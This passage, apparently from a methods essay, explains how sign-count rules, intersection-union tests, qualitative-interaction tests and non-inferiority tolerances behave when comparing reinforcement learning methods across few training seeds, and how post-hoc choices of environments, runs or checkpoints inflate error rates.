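The next table gives this bound and the corresponding one for a single loss.

| Training seeds | Upper bound with no losses | Upper bound with one loss |
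|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |

A method that wins on all five of five seeds could still lose on almost half of all seeds. It would need 29 wins in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it loses on fewer than 10 per cent of seeds, 59 to show that it loses on fewer than 5 per cent, and 299 for fewer than 1 per cent.

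The same bounds apply if the tester counts failed runs, defined as runs that score below a fixed threshold, instead of losses to the baseline. The two counts can differ, because a candidate run that scores 8 beats a baseline run that scores 5 even if both robots fall over immediately. Other formulas give slightly different bounds. For example, with no failures in 50 seeds, the number used in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the two-sided 95 per cent Wilson interval, a common approximation, has an upper limit of 7.1 per cent.

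### Why unanimity becomes harsher with more seeds

A method with a 90 per cent chance of winning each pair passes the unanimity rule with probability 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of seeds. This is 0.59 with five seeds, 0.35 with ten and 0.12 with twenty. The rule therefore penalises researchers who use more seeds, and claims of "better in every seed" are hard to compare between papers with different numbers of seeds.

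A tester can avoid this by letting k depend on n. The tester can fix the error rate by choosing the smallest k that a method with even odds of winning on each seed would reach at most 5 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the tester can fix a tolerated losing share, such as 20 per cent, and choose the smallest k that a method with exactly that losing share would reach at most 5 per cent of the time.

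| Seeds | k for a 5% error rate | Chance that a 90% winner passes | k for a losing share below 20% | Chance that a 90% winner passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 59% | none | – |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | none | – |
| 20 | 15 | 99% | 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 32 | over 99% | 45 | 62% |

A rule that fixes only the error rate tolerates a true losing share of just under 50 per cent. As n grows, the required share of wins falls towards one half, so a method that loses 18 of 50 pairs still passes. This is reasonable for deciding which method usually wins, but it gives little support for a claim that the candidate is reliable, which needs a lower limit on the losing share. If the limit is 20 per cent, a method cannot pass with fewer than 14 seeds, even if it wins every pair, and a method with a true losing share of 10 per cent often fails even with 50 seeds.

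The criterion for each seed matters as much as k. *Natural Ungrokking* requires a behaviour to appear in at least two of three seeds. A behaviour that appears in half of all runs passes this rule in 50 per cent of experiments, but one that appears in 5 per cent of runs passes in only 0.7 per cent. Requiring each seed's gain to exceed a margin makes a sign rule stricter in the same way. If there is no true gain and the differences are normally distributed, each seed passes a margin of one standard deviation with probability 0.16. A three-of-five rule then has an error rate of 3.1 per cent, the same as five of five with no margin. Setting this margin requires a good estimate of the standard deviation, which a plain sign rule does not need.

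### The case for counting signs

The main advantage of the sign test is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A t-test with a few seeds needs the differences to be approximately normal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that even the permutation test it uses on paired differences needs exchangeability within pairs, or independent differences that are symmetric about zero. Failed runs tend to make differences asymmetric. One objection is that the sign test gains this generality by addressing an easier question, since it doesn't test the mean.

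Counting signs also keeps one run with a very large gain from deciding the result. A candidate with gains of 40, −1, −1, −2 and −1 has a mean gain of 7 but wins only one pair in five. But this protection is incomplete. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) compares two ways of collecting attempts for training language-model agents with reinforcement learning. On task types held out from training, the proposed method gained 0.6, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points in three seeds. All three signs are positive, but one seed supplies about three quarters of the total gain, and a few different test episodes could reverse the sign of a gain as small as 0.6.

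Sign rules are also easy to audit if the score was fixed in advance, because anyone with a table of scores for each run can repeat the count. *Luck Is Not Skill* also reports differences on a harder "challenge" test. They were +7.3, +1.6 and +7.3 points when averaged over three checkpoints, but +7.5, −9.5 and +12.5 at the end of training. The method passes a unanimity rule on the averaged scores and fails it on the final ones, so an auditor has to check when the researchers chose which checkpoints to use.

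### The case against

The rule's most serious weakness is that it ignores the size of differences. Luan and colleagues trained Connect Four agents with a reward for winning, then added a second reward with its sign deliberately reversed, so that it favoured bad moves. Wins fell from 103 of 180 games to 5 of 180, with a collapse in all three seeds. The two-sided sign test gives p = 0.25, the same as if each seed had lost one extra game. In the example table, ignoring size favours the candidate. Its fifth run loses 8 points on mean shifted return and 29 on the run minimum, but a sign rule counts one loss on either measure.

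Testers can partly fix this by reporting the differences alongside the count, or by adding a second condition, such as a limit on the largest acceptable loss. With a limit of 10 points, the candidate would pass a four-of-five rule on mean shifted return but fail on the run minimum. The limit needs a practical justification, and the binomial error rates apply only to the count.

The other common objection is low power. For small gains and normally distributed differences, the sign test needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many pairs as a t-test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, even a t-test-style comparison needs about 16 seeds per method to establish a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. If the runs are independent and normally distributed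 with that standard deviation, a method with a true gain of 2 points wins only 61 per cent of pairs and passes a five-seed unanimity rule in 8.5 per cent of experiments. A method with a true gain of 5 points passes in only a quarter of experiments.

This comparison assumes that the differences are normally distributed. When extreme differences are common, they inflate the standard deviation and weaken the t-test, but their size doesn't affect the sign test, which can then need fewer pairs. With three or five seeds, however, failing the sign test is still weak evidence that the candidate is no better.

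### Three seeds and a p-value of 0.004

A result from outside reinforcement learning shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of choosing training data that helps language models use long documents. The method involves continued pretraining, not learning from rewards, despite its name. The researchers trained models with this method and an earlier one, using the same three seeds for both, and measured the average score on a long-document benchmark.

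| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EntropyLong (earlier method) | 74.93 | 75.15 | 74.84 |
| PolicyLong | 76.67 | 76.60 | 76.65 |
| Difference | +1.74 | +1.45 | +1.81 |

The mean difference is 1.67, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.19. The t statistic is therefore 1.67/(0.19/√3), or about 15.1, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.004 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.19 to 2.14. A sign test on the same three differences gives p-values of 0.125 one-sided and 0.25 two-sided, the lowest it can give with three seeds.

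The t-test gives stronger evidence when the differences are close to one another. The gains of 0.6, 1.0 and 5.2 points in *Luck Is Not Skill* have a larger mean, 2.3, but the same t-test gives a p-value of 0.26 and an interval from about −4.1 to 8.6. A unanimity rule cannot distinguish these two results, although the evidence for an average gain is much stronger in the first.

The value of 0.004 depends on normality, which three runs are too few to check. If one run in five failed badly, three runs would include no failures 51 per cent of the time, and their differences could still be close together. Three wins are compatible with a true losing share of up to 63 per cent. Jia and colleagues therefore have good evidence of a gain in typical runs and very little evidence about rare failures. The stricter criterion, which ignores pairing, is also met, since every PolicyLong run beats every EntropyLong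 run, but its one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

Three seeds can also be unusually good by luck. In *Two Routes to the Middle*, one method's first three seeds averaged 69.60 per cent, the same as its best three out of 16, while all 16 averaged 68.88 per cent. The researchers had fixed the seeds by number before the runs, so they had not selected the best ones. If all 16 scores were different, the first three had a 1 in 560 chance of being the best three. The paper reports both averages and uses sign tests only as a robustness check, because even eight seeds that all agreed in sign would give a one-sided p-value of 0.0039, which would not meet its corrected significance level.

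### Sign rules in reinforcement learning

Explicit acceptance rules based on signs seem to be rare in reinforcement learning, where most papers that count signs use them to describe results. Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, come close to a pure sign rule. They compress the store of past experience that agents learn from, and compare methods on twelve Atari games with ten seeds each. They drop ties and call a method better if a one-sided sign test over the 120 pairs gives a p-value of at most 0.05. Without ties, a method needs 70 wins, so it can lose 50 pairs (42 per cent) and still pass. The test describes the average chance of winning on those twelve games. For a claim about new games, the ten pairs from one game are not independent trials.

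*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) uses a k-of-n rule with an absolute criterion instead of a comparison. The agent in its experiments sees only part of the state and tends to drift away from a good policy during training. Gözel had suspected that fading exploration noise caused this drift, and predicted that holding the noise constant would preserve the good policy. A run counted as a success if its final cost was between 0.20 and 0.27 and its control response was not too strong. Three of five seeds had to agree for a verdict, and two control conditions had to behave as expected before anyone read it.

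None of the five runs kept the good policy, which is strong evidence against the prediction. If at least half of all runs would keep it, the chance of seeing none in five is at most 3.1 per cent. Meeting a three-of-five rule would be only weak support for a positive claim, because a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs meets that rule half the time.

A follow-up experiment shows how little a count of five runs can establish. Gözel tested whether a certain level of noise stops the policy from drifting, and predicted that at least four of five runs would drift at the lowest noise level and at most one at a higher level. Two runs drifted at each level. If the true share at the higher level were 20 per cent, two or more of five runs would drift in 26 per cent of experiments. Gözel concludes that no threshold exists, based partly on a fitted slope of −0.17 ± 0.58 across all the noise levels.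 But a slope of −0.7, which is within that range, would take the share of drifting runs from about two thirds to one third. The results don't support the predicted threshold, but they don't rule out a moderate effect.

Gözel acknowledges that the rule also had a gap, since three of the five runs with constant noise fitted none of the three registered outcomes. A rule based on paired signs covers every case once the tester specifies how to treat ties, but a rule with several categories may leave some runs unclassified or produce no majority.

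A sign pattern can also change from one batch of seeds to the next. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) adds an extra training signal to agents that learn a Chinese card game through self-play. The effects were mixed in the first five training seeds. In the next five, none was positive, and the mean was −0.056, with a t interval from −0.083 to −0.030, which excluded the gain of 0.05 that the researchers had specified in advance as practically important. Over all ten seeds, the mean was −0.030, and the interval, from −0.084 to 0.025, included zero. Training only the second five seeds would have shown a consistent pattern that was absent from the first five.

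That study also repeated the test with 500 new pairs, and the sign stayed the same for four of five seeds. Test noise can therefore reverse a sign even when the policy is already trained. Retesting is most useful for differences close to zero, where the sign is least informative.

In *LocusRL*, a small early sample was also misleading. Adding a reward from a language model appeared to lower performance by 5.6 percentage points over three seeds, but the whole drop came from the first seed. Seven further seeds gave two gains, two losses and three ties. The differences in this second batch averaged only −0.24 points but ranged from −17.2 to +16.7. Luan and colleagues keep the two batches separate and warn that the small average does not mean the reward had no effect.

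In the fine-tuning experiments of Xu and colleagues, STaR improved accuracy in all three seeds, by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, while majority voting improved it in only one. They had tested the first seed on more problems than the other two, so they rescored it on the same 175 problems. The seeds still differed in whether majority voting did more harm than good, so the choice of problems was not the cause.

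Counts that look like seed counts often refer to something else. *RE-SAC* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, averages over seeds first and then counts wins across twelve combinations of simulated robot and physical change. Outside reinforcement learning, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, report that corrections by a simulated human expert significantly improved defect detection in 12 of 15 product categories and harmed none, with 20 data splits per category. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, test a rule that predicts when a detector's score is worse than chance at identifying the cases it should leave undecided. The rule was right in all 15 conditions over ten seeds. These counts show how widely a result holds across conditions, but the binomial bounds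 for training seeds do not apply to them.

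## Rules that combine environments and both returns

Robustness claims usually cover several environments and both mean and worst-case returns, so testers need a rule for combining many signs into one verdict. The simplest rule, counting each combination of environment and return type as one vote, greatly overstates the evidence.

### Counting cells instead of runs

In the example table, the candidate scores higher than the baseline in 17 of the 20 cells. If the cells were 20 independent fair coin tosses, the chance of 17 or more heads would be 1,351/2²⁰, or 0.0013. The candidate has the higher mean shifted return in four of the five pairs of training runs, and the same calculation on those pairs gives a one-sided p-value of 0.19.

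The first calculation is wrong because the four signs in each row come from the same pair of policies, so they are not independent. A run that happened to learn a better gait will probably win in most environments. In the extreme case, the four signs within a run always agree, and the 20 cells contain only five independent results. A rule that requires 15 of 20 wins then has an error rate of 18.8 per cent instead of 2.1 per cent, because four winning runs are enough to produce 16 winning cells. Adding environments makes the miscalculation worse. With 20 environments, four winning runs out of five would produce 80 wins in 100 cells, and the naive p-value would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

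A version of the sign-flip test that swaps whole rows between the methods can still use all the cells. Of the 32 ways to swap rows, two give the candidate at least 17 wins: the observed arrangement and the one with only the fifth row swapped, which gives 19. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. This test still treats the run as the unit, but its p-value is lower than 0.19 because it counts how many environments each run wins.

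### Fifteen runs and five models

The right unit also depends on the claim. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a language model learns from a copy of itself that can see the worked solution. The method does not train on rewards, but the comparison has the same structure as a robustness test. They trained five models that reason at length before answering, with three seeds each, on mathematics problems. They then tested every model on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

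All 15 trained models scored below the models they started from. When the scores are split by competition, 44 of the 45 differences are negative and the other is a tie to three decimal places. If the results are treated as independent, the one-sided p-value is 0.00003 for the 15 runs and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the 44 differences.

A claim about one of the models can be tested on three training runs, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.125. A claim about models of this kind can be tested on five models, which lowers the minimum to 0.031. But four of the five belong to the Qwen3 family, so the five may not be independent. If each family counted as one example, there would be only two, and the minimum would be 0.25.

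The three differences for each model also share a single base score. If the base model scored high by chance, all three differences shift downwards. OLMo-7B-Think, the one model outside the Qwen3 family, had a base score of 0.612 and scored 0.604, 0.594 and 0.596 after training. A score from 1,440 attempts can have a standard error of up to 0.013 from sampling alone, which is almost as large as the average drop of 0.014. The smallest Qwen3 model dropped by 0.058 on average, which is far too much for a lucky base score to explain.

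Kaur and colleagues' 95 per cent intervals exclude zero for the four Qwen3 models but not for OLMo, whose interval runs from −0.031 to 0.002. The bootstrap they describe redraws only the problems and keeps the same three runs, so it does not measure how much other seeds would differ, although they say the intervals cover both the replicated runs and the choice of problems. A t interval over OLMo's three seeds runs from about −0.027 to −0.001, but it ignores the choice of problems and the noise in the base score.

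The effect also depends on the training data. When Kaur and colleagues trained OLMo-7B-Think on number puzzles instead, its average over four tests rose by 0.016, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.030. The 15 matching signs are therefore good evidence that this training recipe usually harms such models on this mathematics dataset, but they don't count as 15 tests of self-distillation in general.

### Requiring gains in both returns

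A stricter rule accepts a candidate only if it passes one test on the mean and another on the worst case. Neither test needs a lower error rate to correct for multiple comparisons.

The argument comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1982, considers upholstery fabric that must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at error rate α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Suppose the fabric falls short of standard i. Then

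P(all tests pass) ≤ P(test i passes) ≤ α

An *intersection-union test* accepts a method only if it passes every test. If the method falls short on one of them, wrongly accepting it requires a false pass on that test, and the other tests can only make acceptance less likely. This argument does not require the tests to be independent, and the mean and worst-case returns are not, since they come from the same policies. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) shows that if the tests have different error rates, the overall rate is at most the largest of them. Requiring a method to win on all five seeds for both returns therefore has an error rate of at most about 3.1 per cent.

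The error rate can be much lower. In an example from *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), two independent tests with no true effect in either both pass with probability α², or 0.25 per cent at the 5 per cent level. But Berger shows that the rate approaches α when the product just misses one standard and easily meets the rest. This case includes a reinforcement learning method that greatly raises the mean return and leaves the worst case unchanged.

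For this reason, testers should be wary of offsetting the rule's low power by increasing the error rate of each component test, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes is an option. If both tests used a 10 per cent error rate, a method with a large mean gain and an unchanged worst case would pass almost 10 per cent of the time.

Adding training runs is a safer remedy. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) shows that when all tests must pass, the tester should adjust the power of each test. To guarantee 80 per cent power overall, each of two tests needs 90 per cent power. In the earlier formula for the number of pairs, this raises the factor from 7.8 to about 10.5, so the tester needs roughly a third more pairs.

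Berger (1988), in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means*, constructs a more powerful test with the same maximum error rate. For two independent effects just above zero, it passes about 2.5 per cent of the time instead of 0.25 per cent. It gains this power by also accepting pairs of small gains that are similar in size. Few readers would find it persuasive that the test accepts gains of 0.05 and 0.10 standard errors but does not accept gains of 1.6 and 3.0. The proof also does not cover two positively correlated scores, and a policy's mean and worst-case returns usually are positively correlated.

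### When any one success would count

The error rate behaves very differently if a single success is enough. Suppose a researcher tests a method on ten independent tasks, with five seeds each, and announces an improvement if any task shows five wins in five. If the method has no effect, the chance of at least one such task is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰ = 0.27

Requiring all ten tasks to pass would keep the chance at or below 3.1 per cent. Both rules use the same data and the same ten tests, but the first gives the method ten chances to succeed by luck.

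The Bonferroni correction would allow each task an error rate of 0.5 per cent, which requires eight seeds with matching results. The chance of a false announcement is then 3.8 per cent.

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that the correction is needed only when a significant result on any one of several tests would be enough to establish the claim. Testing more tasks doesn't change the error rate of a claim about one particular task that is tested once. This is correct if the researcher named the task in advance, but if they chose it because it passed, any of the ten tasks could have passed by chance and been chosen.

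In the example table, for example, the candidate gains 11, 10, 12, 12 and 19 points with weak motors, so it wins on all five seeds. If the researcher had named weak motors as the target condition beforehand, the one-sided p-value would be 0.031. If the researcher could have chosen any of the four environments after seeing the results, the chance of a false success would be up to 12.5 per cent.

### Environments where a method does harm

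Averages over environments can also hide the fact that a method helps in some conditions and harms in others. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment may help some patients and harm others. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) distinguishes a *quantitative interaction*, where the effect differs in size between groups but keeps its sign, from a *qualitative interaction*, where the sign changes. For example, a robot-control method that scores 12 points higher than the alternative on dry floors and 3 points higher on wet ones is the better choice on both, but if it scores 3 points lower on wet floors, the better choice depends on the floor.

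A measured loss in one environment does not establish a qualitative interaction, because noise alone can turn a small gain negative. Gail and Simon proposed the standard test in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that the true effects are either all at least zero or all at most zero. If D(e) is the estimated effect in environment e and SE(e) its standard error, the tester calculates

Q⁺ = Σ (D(e)/SE(e))² over environments with D(e) > 0

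Q⁻ = Σ (D(e)/SE(e))² over environments with D(e) < 0

and rejects the null hypothesis if the smaller of the two exceeds a critical value. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) explains the statistic as the distance from the estimates to the nearest set of effects without a sign change, with less weight on imprecise estimates. At the 5 per cent level, the critical value is 2.71 for two groups and 5.43 for four.

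Since 2.71 is 1.645 squared, the two-group test requires a gain in one group and a loss in the other, each significant in a one-sided test. It is therefore another rule that requires every component to pass.

In the example table, the candidate's average gain is positive in all four environments, so Q⁻ is zero and there is no evidence of a sign change for the method as a whole. The fifth pair of policies, however, has differences of −5, −5, −41 and +19. If each cell has a standard error of 4.5 points, as in the earlier hypothetical example, each difference has a standard error of 6.3. Q⁻ is then about 43 and Q⁺ about 9.0. The smaller value exceeds 5.43, and the p-value is about 0.009. Test noise is therefore unlikely to explain the sign change between these two policies, but the result does not show how often a sign change would occur in other training runs.

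The medical test assumes that each group contains different patients, but a robustness test evaluates the same policies in every environment, so the estimates can be correlated. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024) cites published critical values for two correlated estimates. Positive correlation does not raise the two-group error rate above 5 per cent, but perfect negative correlation would raise it to 10 per cent when neither environment has a true effect.

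For several environments, a combination of the previous rules is easier to adapt. One test checks whether the method helps in at least one environment, and another checks whether it harms in at least one. Each test needs a correction for the number of environments, but requiring both to pass needs no further correction. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies a test of this form to data that Gail and Simon had analysed. The two component p-values are 0.0403 and 0.0203, so the combined p-value is 0.0403, the larger of the two. The original test gives 0.0877 on the same data. The newer procedure can then identify which groups benefit and which are harmed.

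Zhou and Wei tested ODRB, their robust training method for two-player games, against a version without the robustness term. ODRB did worse on two benchmarks and better on a third. On a small attack-and-defence game, its worst-case return was 0.660, against 0.822 for the non-robust version. On a queue-guarding game, the non-robust version's return fell more under shift, from 4.077 to 2.008, but stayed above ODRB's, which fell from 1.154 to 1.080. On the third benchmark, ODRB led by 0.574 to 0.498. These averages come from three seeds for the small games and five for the third benchmark. They suggest a qualitative interaction without establishing one, but they rule out the claim that ODRB raises worst-case return everywhere.

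### Four outcomes and a tolerance for loss

Requiring a gain in both returns usually rules out a method that raises the mean and leaves the worst case exactly unchanged, though such a method is useful. It passes the worst-case test in only about 5 per cent of experiments, however many runs the tester adds. A tester who wants to accept such methods needs a *tolerance* t, the largest worst-case loss they would accept in return for a higher mean. The worst-case test then checks whether the difference is above −t instead of above zero. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* uses the same combination for software, requiring a gain on at least one measure and no unacceptable loss on the others.

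The next table gives invented 90 per cent intervals for the paired differences. The lower end of each interval is a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

| Outcome | Mean return | Worst-case return | Verdict with t = 0 | Verdict with t = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Both improve | 4 to 10 | 2 to 12 | Both returns higher | Both returns higher |
| Only the mean improves | 4 to 10 | −3 to 5 | Mean higher, worst case undecided | Mean higher, worst-case loss below 5 |
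| Only the worst case improves | −9 to −3 | 6 to 16 | Worst case higher, mean lower | The same |
| Mixed signs | −6 to 9 | −20 to 18 | Undecided | Undecided |

When both returns improve, the researcher can claim a higher mean and a higher worst-case return on the stated grid. Neither result shows that every training run improves, because both intervals describe averages over runs.

When only the mean clearly improves, the decision depends on the interval for the change in worst-case return. In the table, a loss of 3 points is plausible, so a user who tolerates no loss can't decide, while one who tolerates a loss of 5 points can accept the method. If the interval ran from −14 to −6, both users should reject the method. If it ran from −8 to 2, neither could decide, because the loss might or might not exceed 5 points.

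A smaller tolerance requires more runs. Suppose two methods have the same true worst-case return, and their paired differences have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 pairs, the tester has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a loss of about 4.6 points or more. Halving that tolerance takes about four times as many pairs.

When only the worst-case return improves, the result is a trade-off. In *RRLS*, M2TD3's worst-case return on Ant was 2,303 higher than domain randomisation's, but its average return was 1,924 lower. A researcher can claim better worst-case performance while stating the loss in average return. Calling the method better overall requires a second tolerance, for losses in average return, because a tolerance for worst-case losses does not cover them.

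Mixed signs can have several causes. If the signs differ between environments and a test for qualitative interaction is significant, the researcher can report where the method helps and where it harms. If they differ between training runs, the researcher should report the failed runs and how many there were. If the intervals are simply wide, the comparison is undecided. The researcher can conclude that the methods perform equally only if the whole interval lies within a small range around zero, such as −2 to 2.

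The tolerance has to come from the task. For example, a warehouse operator might know that a robot can lose 5 points and still finish its shift. Zhou and Wei's ten paired differences show the problem with choosing the tolerance from the data. ODRB won seven pairs, lost two and tied one, and its largest observed loss was 0.0018. With a tolerance of 0.002, all ten pairs would pass. If each pair had an even chance of passing, that would happen in 1 of 1,024 experiments. But anyone who chose 0.002 after seeing the differences would have guaranteed that all ten passed.

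### Verdicts for the example table

Here, the worst-case score for the example table is the run minimum, which is each policy's lowest cell. The 90 per cent t interval for the candidate's advantage is −0.9 to 15.3 on the mean and −14.0 to 20.4 on the run minimum.

| Rule | Result | Accepts the candidate? | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15 of 20 cells positive | 17 | Yes | 18.8% if signs agree within each run |
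| All four environment averages positive | 4 | Yes | 50% if environments always agree |
| At least 4 of 5 runs positive on both scores | 4 and 4 | Yes | Up to 18.8% |
| All 5 runs positive on both scores | 4 and 4 | No | Up to 3.1% |
| Mean gain above 0, loss in run minimum below 10 | Lower bounds −0.9 and −14.0 | No | About 5% if differences are normal |

The three rules that accept the candidate can have high error rates. Under the last rule, both returns are undecided. Raising the tolerance to 15 points would satisfy the worst-case condition, but the mean return would still narrowly fail its own. A tolerance of 15 points is also more than a third of the baseline's average run minimum of 40.2.

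A tolerance for the average loss also differs from a limit on each run's loss. Even if more runs showed that failures like the fifth run's are rare, that run would still be unacceptable to a user whose per-run limit it exceeds.

### Choosing the rule after the results

All of these error rates assume that the tester fixed the rule before seeing the results. Removing one environment afterwards can change the outcome. If the tester removes the heavy torso from the example table, the paired differences in mean return become 11, 11, 11, 11 and 3, and those in the run minimum become 11, 10, 12, 12 and 17, so the candidate now passes five of five on both returns. The tester could easily justify the removal, perhaps by arguing that the simulated torso was unrealistically heavy.

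A tester who may keep the whole grid or drop any one environment has five chances to pass, so the published error rate of 3.1 per cent would not apply. For the mean alone, the true error rate can be as high as 15.6 per cent. Letting the tester also choose the score or the worst-case definition adds more chances.

Replacing a failed run has a similar effect. Suppose the tester retrains one losing run, on the grounds that something must have gone wrong, and keeps the new result. A candidate with even odds in each pair then passes five of five with probability

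1/32 + (5/32) · (1/2) = 0.109

This is more than three times the stated rate. Software faults do happen, but the criteria for declaring one should not depend on the return and should apply equally to the baseline.

Choosing checkpoints by their test scores can bias the comparison even more. Suppose all policies are equally good and each measured score has independent noise. The tester measures ten checkpoints of every candidate run on the test grid and keeps the highest score, but measures only the final checkpoint of each baseline run. The baseline has only one of the eleven scores in each pair, so the candidate wins each pair with probability 10/11 and wins all five pairs in 62 per cent of experiments. Errors in successive checkpoints are usually correlated, which reduces the effect. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing checkpoints in the nominal environment, or on separate shifted environments,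 with the same procedure for both methods.

On the original version of Zhou and Wei's third benchmark, the two methods had almost identical worst-case returns, 0.4561 for ODRB and 0.4562 for the non-robust version. Zhou and Wei then redesigned the shift to penalise aggressive play, and ODRB led at all five tested levels with either of two settings. The new version is a reasonable test of whether ODRB learns more cautious play, and the paper reports both versions. But the new results are not evidence about a typical shift, because Zhou and Wei designed this one to separate the methods.

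Some statisticians dispute how far later choices affect error rates. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* holds that the inflation does not occur under another approach, formal inference, where the error rate applies to the decision that the researcher formally states. Even on this view, a reader who wants to know how often a laboratory's announced improvements are false needs to know what else the laboratory could have announced.

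To keep the stated error rate, the tester should write down the following before testing:

- the grid, its weights and the checkpoint
- the definition of each score and the number of training runs
- the required number of wins or the confidence level, and the tolerance
- the treatment of ties, crashes and missing cells

Testers can still explore their results if they base the final verdict on new training runs. Kaur and colleagues based their main comparison on one seed per model, then trained two more per model to check whether the result depended on those runs. All ten additional runs also fell below their base models. In the example table, the first five pairs suggest that the candidate is better except when the torso is heavy. A tester could state that claim before training new pairs of runs, then apply the five-of-five rule to the new pairs in the three remaining environments. The published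 table should still include the heavy torso, because the tester narrowed the claim only after seeing the candidate fail there.
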